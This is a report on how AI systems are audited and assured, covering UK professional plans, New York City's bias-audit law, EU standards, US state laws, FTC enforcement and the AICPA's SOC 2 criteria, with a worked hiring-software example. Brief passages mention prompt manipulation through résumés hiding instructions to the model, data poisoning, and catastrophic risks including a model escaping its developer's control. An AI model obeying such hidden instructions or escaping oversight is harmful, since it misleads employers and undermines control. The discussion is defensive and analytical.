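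Later research focuses more on competence. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts, who broadly agreed that people doing AI assurance need technical knowledge, familiarity with the law and experience of managing risk. They disagreed about how much of each is needed and about who should accredit or certify auditors. Some also worried that standards could narrow an audit too much. For instance, an auditor with a fixed list of bias tests might not look for a problem the list omits. *Going pro?* recommends separate certification tracks for different specialisms, since someone who can audit a bank's lending model may know little about social media.

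Commercial pressures will shape the profession too. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes algorithmic auditing as driven largely by traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital. In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found limited evidence that current approaches to AI assurance work, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026). It also warned that many still rely on self-assessment and voluntary disclosure.

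None of these studies measured how often AI auditors reach the wrong conclusion. Researchers could start by recalculating the impact ratios from the original logs for a random sample of bias audits, much as the engineering colleges repeated the pollution readings in Gujarat. They would need vendors to provide the logs, and vendors would be less likely to volunteer them if they had problems to hide.

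### The UK's plan for a profession

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) aims to improve a market that it valued at £1.01 billion in 2024. It acknowledges that the quality of the goods and services on sale is unclear, and cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

The government considered three ways to help buyers identify good providers.

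| Option | What receives approval | Expected benefit | Main difficulty | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | An individual | Firms can show that their staff are qualified | Requires training courses and an agreed set of skills | Begin preparing now |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | More consistent work across firms | Methods are still changing and often tailored to the client | Wait |
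| Accreditation | A firm | Credibility at home and abroad | Few suitable standards exist | Wait |

The roadmap warns that certifying a method for bias audits could imply a consensus that does not exist and make the method harder to improve. Certification can also be too slow and expensive for small firms. The roadmap cites the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval took six months to a year on average. Accreditation would be difficult because assurance firms do such different work. At the time, UKAS, the national accreditation body, was still piloting accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers.

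These are sensible reasons to delay the other two options, but they also make it hard to certify individuals. Examiners cannot easily mark a question on how to audit for bias if experts disagree about the answer. The government partly recognised this. It thought it might be too early for a professional standard and a regulated industry body, and proposed to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. Auditing could then become the first specialism with its own certification.

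The roadmap lists four barriers to a trustworthy market: quality, skills, access to information and innovation. It does not list clients choosing and paying their own auditors as a barrier. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that this is a serious omission, although a code of ethics could include rules on independence.

In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to do the preparatory work, initially for one year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. BCS, Britain's professional body for IT, leads the consortium, whose other members include UKAS, the certifier BSI and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Some members could profit from the profession they are designing, since BCS sells qualifications and BSI sells certification.

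BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the work due in the first year, including the code of ethics, the skills framework and a statement of the information auditors need from clients. The code is meant to cover independence, and people will probably show that they follow it through a professional register. The consortium has not yet decided between certification, which usually involves training and exams, and registration, in which a body assesses someone's existing skills and experience.

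Progress has been modest. In September 2026 the sector still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). The government had promised to open applications for an £11 million fund for new assurance methods in spring 2026, but in September techUK was still planning to discuss the fund's priorities "as it opens". The National Physical Laboratory has launched a Centre for AI Measurement, which may eventually help more than the code of ethics will, because auditors have few settled methods for testing AI behaviour.

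techUK is a trade association and leads the consortium's industry advisory group, so it has an interest in presenting the plan as a success. Its latest paper, Buckley (2026), in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, describes delivery of the roadmap as "well underway". It asks the government to support flexible routes to certification and to treat procurement staff as people who make decisions about AI governance. That second request could help with auditors' incentives. A large buyer could refuse audits from firms it does not trust, or choose the auditor itself and pay for the work.

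### What an individual credential proves

People can already earn qualifications in AI auditing. ISACA, an international association for IT auditors and security specialists, launched its Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) credential in 2025. Candidates must pass an exam and already hold ISACA's general IT audit qualification or certain other audit qualifications. The UK government also mentions an AI governance certificate from the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, as a source of some relevant skills. In 2025, the government found that none of the existing certifications in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation, so buyers have less independent evidence of their quality.

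The AAIA is reasonable evidence that someone has a background in auditing and has studied AI, but it doesn't show that a particular audit was done well. The hiring vendor could choose an AAIA holder who had designed its bias tests the year before. It could also choose an independent one but allow only two days for the audit and withhold the application log. Even with enough time and access, an auditor who knows IT controls well may lack the statistical training to see that 30 disabled applicants are too few to support a conclusion.

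Employers should also ask where an AAIA holder works. At a licensed accounting firm, the holder's SOC 2 work is subject to the firm's quality controls and peer review. A self-employed holder must follow ISACA's code of ethics, but the client paying for the audit may be the only one who checks it.

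## What laws require of AI audits

Laws can require companies to hire auditors, which a code of ethics for auditors can't do. They can also punish companies for false claims that an audit would have exposed. Legislators still have to decide what the auditor measures and what happens after a bad result, and most of the laws below leave at least one of these decisions largely to the company being audited.

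### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to products like the hiring vendor's. Since July 2023, an employer in the city may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance that it will use the tool.

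The city's rules are precise about the arithmetic. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, for each racial or ethnic category, and for each combination of the two. The combinations can reveal a gap that the simpler figures hide. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 people in each of four groups and advances these shares:

| | Category A | Category B | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
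| Men | 40% | 24% | 32% |
| Women | 24% | 40% | 32% |
| Men and women together | 32% | 32% | 32% |

The impact ratio is 1.00 for both sex and race. But women in category A and men in category B advance at 0.60 times the rate of the other two groups, and the auditor has to report that.

The rules work less well for tools that give applicants a score. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and 500 in each group score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1.00. If the employer interviews only applicants who score above 90, and 100 from the first group and 60 from the second do, the ratio of the groups' interview rates is 0.60. The rules do not require the auditor to calculate this second ratio.

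The required calculations do not cover age or disability. An auditor may also leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids publishing meaningless ratios, but may leave the smallest groups with no figure. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for the algorithm auditing firm Eticas, built software for these audits. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they list data reliability, demographic inclusiveness and the impact ratio itself among the difficulties they met.

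The law sets no minimum ratio. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), it imposes no obligations on an employer whose audit reveals a disparity. An employer could publish the ratio of 0.70 and keep using the vendor's software. Discrimination law would still apply, though, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could read the published figure, so an employer that expects a poor ratio has a good reason to avoid the audit.

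### Who may perform the audit

The auditor must be able to exercise "objective and impartial judgment". The rules exclude anyone who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, works for the employer or the vendor, or has a financial interest in either. But auditors need no licence, accreditation or qualification, and the company under audit can choose and pay them.

Auditors also have a lot of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave them to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. If recruiters override the software's recommendations more often for one group, an audit of the tool alone would miss this.

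### Few audits, and little enforcement

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites another count, in which companies published only 19 audits in the law's first six months.

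These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law, because some presumably used no such tool and others may have decided that the law did not apply to theirs. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that says its recruiters weigh the score equally with the interview can conclude that it needs no audit, and outsiders cannot easily check that claim. When an employer has posted nothing, nobody can tell whether it is breaking the law or exempt from it, and Wright and colleagues named their paper after this problem.

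Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.80. Hiring tools in New York may be that good, but employers with worse results may have decided they were exempt, or stopped using the tool before they had to publish. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged the enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. They also made 12 test calls to the city about hiring tools, and operators routed only three correctly.

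The department received only two complaints in the period, which is unsurprising because applicants learn about a tool mainly from the notice that the employer is supposed to post. An employer that ignores the law completely is therefore less likely to attract a complaint than one that posts a notice and a bad ratio. According to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department struggled most to identify violations when employers disclosed neither the tool nor an audit.

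The fines would be large enough if employers expected to pay them. The maximum is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of use counts separately. An employer that used an unaudited tool on 250 days could owe up to:

500 + 249 × 1,500 = $374,000

If an audit costs $20,000, an employer that cared only about money would order one if it saw more than about a 5% chance of paying the maximum:

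20,000 ÷ 374,000 ≈ 0.053

There were two complaints in two years, and reviews missed most problems, so many employers could reasonably have put the chance lower. That may change, because the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but employers could still publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the software.

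### The European Union's standards

The EU's AI Act relies more on technical standards. It treats AI for hiring as high-risk, so the vendor would have to meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy before selling its software in Europe. The vendor would not usually need an outside auditor, because providers assess their own conformity for most of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, including hiring. The EU's Digital Services Act does require independent audits, but those are for very large online platforms.

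The Act's requirements are general, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard, then checks it against the Act. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", so the authorities have to show that the provider broke the rules. A provider may comply in some other way, but must then show that it meets the Act's requirements.

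Article 40 of the Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, grants the presumption of conformity only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". A standard on record-keeping would therefore not help the vendor if a regulator questioned its impact ratio.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 is not enough

Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company a presumption of conformity with the Act, because the European Commission has not listed the standard in the Official Journal for this purpose. The Commission wanted a different standard because it considers the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 out of line with Article 17.

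Under ISO/IEC 42001, the vendor sets its own objectives and its managers can accept the risk that remains. Article 17 is about complying with the Act, and it requires a compliance strategy, procedures for testing the system before and after release, and a process for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. A certified vendor would already have some of the policies and records it needs, but would have to add the rest.

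CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286 to fill this gap. They adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision listing it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard covers one of the ten areas in which the Commission asked for standards, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything". As first enacted, Article 40 ties the presumption for high-risk systems to Section 2 of the Act's chapter on them, but Article 17 is in Section 3, so a company that relies on EN 18286 should check exactly what the Commission's decision grants.

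The other standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025 and then extended the deadline to August 2025, but the standards bodies missed both dates. As of that update, all the standards except EN 18286 were still in development, including prEN 18283, the draft on bias, which matters most to job applicants.

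Late standards helped postpone parts of the European Union's AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites them as one reason compliance has been more burdensome than expected. It moves the start date of the rules for hiring software and other systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, the date moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

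So a hiring vendor has 16 more months to comply. Waiting for the last standard would be unwise, because the duties apply from December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready, unless legislators postpone them again.

Standards committees may end up making some of the choices that New York's legislators avoided, such as how to test for bias and how much difference between groups is acceptable. Their members are unelected experts from industry, academia and civil society. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the committees' work on AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

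### Colorado and Texas

Some American legislators have tried to reward companies for following a framework. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required companies that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring, to take "reasonable care". They could have shown this with a risk management programme consistent with the NIST AI RMF, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), or with ISO/IEC 42001.

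That law never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). The new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the yearly impact assessments. It also removes every reference to algorithmic discrimination and leaves the matter to existing law, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The remaining provisions mostly concern transparency, documentation and consumers' rights when a tool "materially influences" a decision. A lawsuit by x.AI could still delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

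Anyone still selling ISO/IEC 42001 certification or NIST assessments as a defence under Colorado's AI Act is therefore out of date.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. The company doesn't need a certificate or an outside auditor to use this defence. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably qualify as a recognised framework, although the Act doesn't name it.

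A court might struggle to apply this defence. Users of NIST's profile choose which suggestions to follow, so it is unclear what substantial compliance would mean. A company that had taken a third of the actions might argue that the others were irrelevant. An audit report would be useful evidence in such a dispute, but only if the auditor had recorded which actions counted towards compliance and why. The Act also refers to the most recent version of the profile, so NIST could alter the defence by revising its guidance.

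The defence would seldom matter to the hiring vendor. Texas prohibits AI systems built or used with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the Act, unequal results alone do not prove intent, so a ratio of 0.70 would not by itself be a violation.

Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The Act doesn't mention a framework or require employers to order an audit, but it gives them a reason to check whether their software discriminates before an applicant finds out that it does.

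### Illinois's audits of frontier developers

Illinois is also the first American state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California and New York have similar laws, but they do not require audits.

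The audit requirement applies to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Few hiring vendors will ever be covered, though many build their products on models from companies that will be.

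Each developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages "catastrophic risks". *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes these as incidents in which a model materially contributes to mass casualties or property damage by helping someone make weapons, carrying out attacks autonomously or escaping its developer's control. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements for the framework, including the requirement to keep its own promises.

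The criteria therefore come partly from the company under audit, much as a SOC 2 auditor judges controls against a vendor's commitments to its customers. Suppose one developer promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to withhold any model that scores above a set limit. Another promises only to "consider appropriate testing". The first could fail its audit by skipping one test, while the second might pass by discussing testing at a single meeting. Vague promises therefore lower the risk of failing an audit, although anyone can read the frameworks and compare them. The Act also sets a minimum for what a developer can promise, since it prescribes what a framework must address.

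The auditor might not need to test any model. If a developer promises a test in its framework, records of the test could be enough to show that it kept the promise, even if the test was poor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the new requirement "independent verification", and it is a real improvement on trusting developers' own reports. But the auditor mainly checks the developer's conduct, and a developer could follow its framework faithfully and still release a dangerous model.

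Under Illinois's frontier AI safety law, the developer hires its own auditor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Act has detailed requirements on auditors' competence, screening for conflicts of interest and publication of the report. Illinois is stricter on competence than New York City, which requires no proof of it from its bias auditors. Publication is also a clear improvement on SOC 2, whose detailed reports go only to selected readers. However, the Act does not appear to provide for auditors to be randomly assigned or paid from a central fund, as they were in the Gujarat trial.

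According to Wilson Sonsini, only the state's attorney general can bring a case under the Act, which expressly rules out private lawsuits. Given New York City's experience, the number of cases the attorney general brings will be worth watching. The attorney general has an easier job than the city's department in one respect, because a handful of very large companies will find it hard to hide whether they needed an audit.

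### Liability for unsupported claims

A company that isn't legally required to have an audit can still face legal action over what it says about its AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive claims under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which predates AI by decades.

In 2025, for example, the FTC brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting text written by AI. Workado claimed that the tool was more than 98% accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to the Federal Register (2025). The FTC alleged that independent testing found it just 53% accurate on general-purpose content, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Workado Settles with FTC over Alleged Misrepresentations of AI Accuracy* (2025) reports.

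The gap seems to have come from the training data. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* reports that Workado said it had used a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that Workado had trained the model almost exclusively on academic writing. A test on academic papers might have given a much better figure than 53%, but it would not have supported a claim about text in general.

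The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations. Under the final order, which the FTC approved on 28 August 2025, Workado may not advertise the accuracy of its detection products unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for the claim. The order does not require an audit, and a company's own properly conducted tests could meet this standard. An independent report would be useful evidence if it covered the same product, kind of use and measure as the advertisement.

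This gives vendors a reason to be careful with the word "audited". If the hiring vendor had only a SOC 2 report on security and advertised its software as "independently audited for fairness", the claim would be false, and the report would be evidence of that. An accurate figure can also mislead. If the vendor measured a ratio among warehouse applicants and advertised it to hospitals hiring nurses, it would be making much the same mistake as Workado.

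The FTC usually acts after customers have relied on a claim, and it can pursue only a small share of the exaggerations in advertising. It also needs a claim to challenge, so it has a much weaker basis for acting against a vendor that says nothing about its impact ratio than against one that publishes a wrong figure. This kind of enforcement can therefore make claims more accurate, but it doesn't make vendors disclose anything.

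## AI assurance guidance from the accounting bodies

A vendor that wants independent evidence for a claim about its AI can already hire an accountant. The accounting bodies would like more vendors to do so, but they admit that accountants often lack suitable criteria for judging AI.

### The missing criteria

In July 2025 the AICPA and CPA Canada published a joint paper on the role of accountants in AI assurance. It completes a three-paper series listed by the AICPA (2025), after a general introduction to AI and a paper on governance and risk management. The two bodies' definition of an assurance engagement, as Accounting Today reports it, is much the same as the IAASB's.

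The two bodies identified the lack of suitable criteria as one of the more prominent problems. People expect trustworthy AI to have qualities such as explainability, and two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether a system has them. If the hiring software rejects an applicant with the message "insufficient relevant experience", one auditor might accept that as an explanation and another might dismiss it as a stock phrase.

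A testable criterion would have to be narrower. It might require the software to name, for each rejection, one factor that would lift the applicant's score above the cut-off if it alone were changed. An auditor could check that on a sample of rejected résumés. Applicants might still find the explanations useless, so a pass would not establish that the software is explainable.

The joint paper concluded that accountants should help develop the criteria themselves, according to NYSSCPA's *CPA Canada AICPA Report Highlights Importance of Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2025). The AICPA is well placed to do this. Its committee for the SOC 2 criteria consults the public on drafts but can issue criteria without clearance from the AICPA's council or board, according to the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020). Criteria the committee issues are suitable by definition, so it could give auditors a recognised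 benchmark for AI fairly quickly. The AICPA has adapted its criteria to new subjects before. In March 2020 it introduced a SOC examination for supply chains, and its staff amended the Trust Services Criteria to fit.

Accountants can judge whether a definition is clear and whether someone can check the resulting figure, but they have no special authority on how large a gap in selection rates is acceptable. Choosing that threshold also calls for statisticians, employment lawyers and job applicants, and applicants are unlikely to answer a consultation on attestation. The accounting profession sells the audits, which gives it a reason to prefer criteria that are easy to audit over criteria that matter more to applicants.

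Accounting bodies, whose members stand to gain from AI assurance work, describe demand for it as strong. *The trust problem with AI*, from British Columbia's professional accounting body, CPABC, reports that organisations want help with everything from the reliability of their algorithms to their governance. It also cites a survey in which only 34% of Canadians were somewhat willing to trust the outputs of AI systems, but public distrust does not show that anyone will pay for an audit. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025) names PwC as a firm that already takes the approach it recommends. Many other firms were still only exploring AI assurance as a service in 2025, according to Lexpert's *Accountants can help allay privacy, bias, misuse issues arising from AI*.

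### What firms already sell

Accounting firms already offer AI assurance services, although there are no official AI criteria yet. The table lists the main services a firm could offer the hiring vendor and what an employer would learn from each about the impact ratio of 0.70.

| Service | What the accountant does | Assurance | What an employer learns about the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness assessment | Looks for gaps in controls and suggests improvements | None | Nothing, unless the vendor shares the advice |
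| Agreed-upon procedures | Carries out agreed steps, such as recalculating the ratio for March | None; the report lists findings | The ratio for March |
| AI risk report | Assesses how the vendor manages AI risks, using criteria based on a framework such as NIST's | Reasonable in an examination, limited in a review | Whether the vendor measured it, and possibly the figure |
| SOC 2 report with AI controls | Tests controls on matters such as access to the model | Reasonable | Usually nothing |
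| SOC 2+ report | Also tests another framework's controls, such as those in ISO/IEC 42001 | Reasonable | Whether the vendor assessed the effects on applicants |
| Examination of a specific claim | Checks the application log and recalculates the ratio | Reasonable | Whether the claimed figure is right |

A report with a higher level of assurance is not necessarily more useful to a particular reader. An employer worried about bias would learn more from the agreed-upon procedures, which give no assurance, than from a SOC 2 report with AI controls.

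The term "AI risk report" has no fixed meaning and could refer to an examination, a review or consulting work. The employer should therefore check the type of engagement and the criteria, which are usually near the start of the accountant's report. For a SOC 2+ report, the accountant also has to judge whether the added criteria are suitable.

### The October 2026 draft

At the end of October 2026, the AICPA published a draft of new Trust Services Criteria that deals with AI directly, so earlier statements that it had proposed nothing on AI for SOC 2 are out of date. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*, for example, explains that the year's attestation proposals would not revise the Trust Services Criteria. That is still true of those proposals, but the October draft would replace the criteria.

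The draft reorganises the criteria, merges overlapping ones, removes some no longer needed and adds requirements in areas that need more attention, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026). It also adds points of focus on seven AI topics. The second column below gives examples of what the hiring vendor might show an auditor.

| New point of focus | What the vendor might show | Could it bring up the ratio of 0.70? |
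|---|---|---|
| AI governance | Which executive answers for the screening software | Only if that executive receives the bias results |
| Model monitoring | Monthly test results and the name of whoever reviewed them | Yes, if the vendor monitors bias as well as accuracy |
| Prompt manipulation | Tests using résumés with hidden instructions to the model | No |
| Data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading training data | Limits on who can add or change training data | No |
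| Disclosure of AI-generated outputs | A notice to recruiters that a model wrote the candidate summaries | No |
| Management of training data | Records of where the data came from | Possibly, if the records cover how well the data represent applicants |
| Risks from automated decisions | A rule that a recruiter reviews every rejection | Possibly, if the vendor lists unequal selection rates as a risk |

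Most of these topics concern security or record-keeping, which SOC 2 is meant to cover. Testing the model with hidden instructions would benefit employers, since an applicant who tricks the model into a high score takes an interview from someone else. The ratio might come up under four of the seven topics, but only if the vendor had already chosen to look at bias.

Umesh describes all seven as points of focus, which are optional. Any new criteria would be mandatory, so anyone preparing for the change should check the draft for criteria that also apply to their AI.

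### What a point of focus can achieve

A point of focus can matter a great deal to one company and hardly at all to another. A vendor that buys a finished model and never trains it could reasonably ignore the point on data poisoning, at least for its own operations. But if a vendor retrains its model every month on recruiters' latest decisions, a dishonest recruiter could feed it false decisions and change who gets interviews, so the auditor should ask how the vendor prevents this. If the vendor has no control specifically for data poisoning, the auditor might still accept its general controls on access and changes.

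There are good reasons to keep AI out of the SOC 2 criteria. Payroll processors and data centres also need SOC 2 reports, and a company with no models could not sensibly meet a criterion on monitoring them. Methods of attack also change quickly, so guidance on them fits better in the points of focus, which the AICPA can revise without rewriting the criteria, as it did in 2022.

The AICPA could deal with the first problem by writing a conditional criterion, such as "if the system uses a model to make or recommend decisions, the company monitors the model's results". It could also borrow from ISO/IEC 42001 and make companies give a reason for each AI point of focus they leave out. Readers of the report would then at least know what the company skipped and why. Anyone who wants such a change has until 15 January 2027 to propose it.

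Neither change would make SOC 2 an audit of fairness. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* lists bias among the AI risks relevant to SOC reports, along with data quality, model reliability and explainability. But an auditor who asks about the vendor's bias tests will struggle to connect a ratio of 0.70 to any criterion unless the vendor has made a commitment to its customers about selection rates.

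If the AICPA approves the new criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, and companies may adopt them early. If the vendor's examination of calendar year 2028 starts that January, the report would arrive in early 2029, more than two years after the AICPA published the draft. Until then, reports from different vendors could use different editions of the criteria, so employers should check which edition the auditor used before comparing reports.

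### Descriptions and attestation rules

The AICPA's November 2026 draft, which O'Bannon also reported, concerns the system description that management writes for a SOC 2 report. These descriptions could matter a good deal for AI, and KPMG includes them among the AI matters that companies and auditors should consider.

The vendor might currently write that its software "ranks applicants by suitability". An employer could not tell from this that another company's language model does the ranking, or that the vendor's staff adjust the cut-off score every few weeks. A fuller description would name the model's supplier, list the versions in use during the period and explain where a person makes the decision. Because the auditor gives an opinion on the description, an employer could rely on it more than on the vendor's brochure. The employer could also see whether a published impact ratio came from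 a version the vendor had since replaced.

A third set of proposals covers the attestation standards, which govern US accountants' examinations and reviews of any subject. The AICPA (2026) said it wanted to address sustainability information and other emerging areas, including digital assets and cybersecurity. An accountant who examined the vendor's impact ratio would have to follow these standards, although AI was not the main reason for the revision.

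The revision's February 2026 draft contains the new rules for examinations and reviews. Its March draft would amend existing standards to match, including those on agreed-upon procedures and direct examinations, according to Deloitte's *AICPA Releases Proposal Related to Reporting Sustainability Information* (2026). A direct examination, in which the accountant calculates the ratio, might suit a vendor that does not trust its own staff's figures. The US Government Accountability Office, whose standards for government audits build on the AICPA's, responded on 30 June, the day comments on both drafts closed (GAO, 2026).

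Bright Defense expects the rules to make SOC 2 auditors pay more attention to the quality, completeness and reliability of evidence, but warns that the final version may differ. More attention to evidence would improve audits of the impact ratio. The vendor's staff will probably extract the application log with a database query, and a filter in the query could drop the 150 incomplete applications and raise the ratio from 0.70 to 0.82. An auditor who accepted the extract without reading the query would also calculate 0.82 and miss the omission.

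If the AICPA keeps to its proposals, auditors will use the new SOC 2 criteria for more than 17 months before the new attestation rules take effect in June 2029.

### Redrafting "our hiring AI is fair"

Suppose the vendor's website says "our hiring AI is fair", and a large employer asks for an accountant's opinion on that. The accountant should refuse to examine the claim as it stands, because "fair" is too vague to test. Management could replace it with this assertion:

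> From 1 January to 30 June 2028, version 4.2 of our résumé-screening software, with a cut-off score of 70, had an impact ratio of at least 0.80 between women and men who applied for warehouse jobs with our US customers.

The new claim specifies a model version, a population, a metric, a threshold and a period, but it still needs a page of definitions. "Applicant" might mean anyone who submitted a form, even an incomplete one. "Advanced" might mean that the software gave a score of 70 or more, regardless of what the recruiter did next. The definitions should also cover whether a ratio of 0.796 counts as 0.80.

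They also have to cover applicants who do not state their sex. Suppose the software advances 400 of 1,000 men and 280 of 1,000 women, and another 200 applicants leave the question blank. It advances 100 of those 200. If all 100 were men and the 100 it rejected were women, the ratio would be:

(280 ÷ 1,100) ÷ (500 ÷ 1,100) = 0.56

If it was the other way round, the ratio would be:

(380 ÷ 1,100) ÷ (400 ÷ 1,100) = 0.95

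Neither extreme is likely, but blank answers from fewer than one applicant in ten are enough to leave the true ratio very uncertain. The vendor could exclude these applicants from the calculation, as long as it reports how many it excluded.

The next table separates what an auditor could test under the revised SOC 2 from what the claim needs in addition.

| Part of the claim | What the revised SOC 2 could test | What needs separate criteria |
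|---|---|---|
| Version 4.2 and the cut-off of 70 | Whether staff approved and recorded any changes | How to treat the results if either changed during the period |
| Applicants for warehouse jobs | Whether every application reached the software, if the vendor includes processing integrity | Who counts as an applicant, and which jobs are warehouse jobs |
| Impact ratio | At most, whether staff ran the vendor's own bias test | The formula, the groups and the treatment of blank answers |
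| At least 0.80 | Nothing, unless the vendor had promised customers this figure | The threshold and the rounding |
| 1 January to 30 June 2028 | Whether controls worked during those months | Whether the date of application or of screening decides |

SOC 2 can support the claim by showing that the records behind it are reliable, but the auditor needs separate criteria to give an opinion on the ratio. The vendor could order both engagements for the same six months. If the auditor had already tested the controls over the application log for SOC 2, the engagement on the ratio would take less work. The criteria are short enough for the vendor to publish alongside the opinion, so a rejected applicant could read them.

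With the vendor's current ratio of 0.70, the accountant would give an adverse opinion. The vendor could then fix the software or lower the figure in its assertion. Or it could keep the vague claim on its website and never hire the accountant, with no penalty unless a customer or regulator objected.

It could also shop for a better population. Suppose the vendor has ten customers, each with 100 male and 100 female applicants, and the software's underlying selection rates are 40% and 28% at all of them. By luck alone, each customer has about a 25% chance of showing a ratio of 0.80 or more. The chance that at least one does is:

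1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

The vendor could then make a precise and accurate claim about that one customer. An accountant who knew about the other nine should object that the criteria are neither neutral nor complete. But if the vendor supplied only one customer's log, the accountant might not know about the others. The employer that asked for the opinion can prevent this by choosing the population before anyone calculates the ratio.

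### Auditing AI and auditing with AI

Accounting bodies also issue much AI guidance that is unrelated to whether a system is fair or safe. In October 2026 the AICPA published a practice aid for auditors of financial statements. One part covers companies' use of AI in financial reporting, and the other covers auditors' own use of AI tools (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*).

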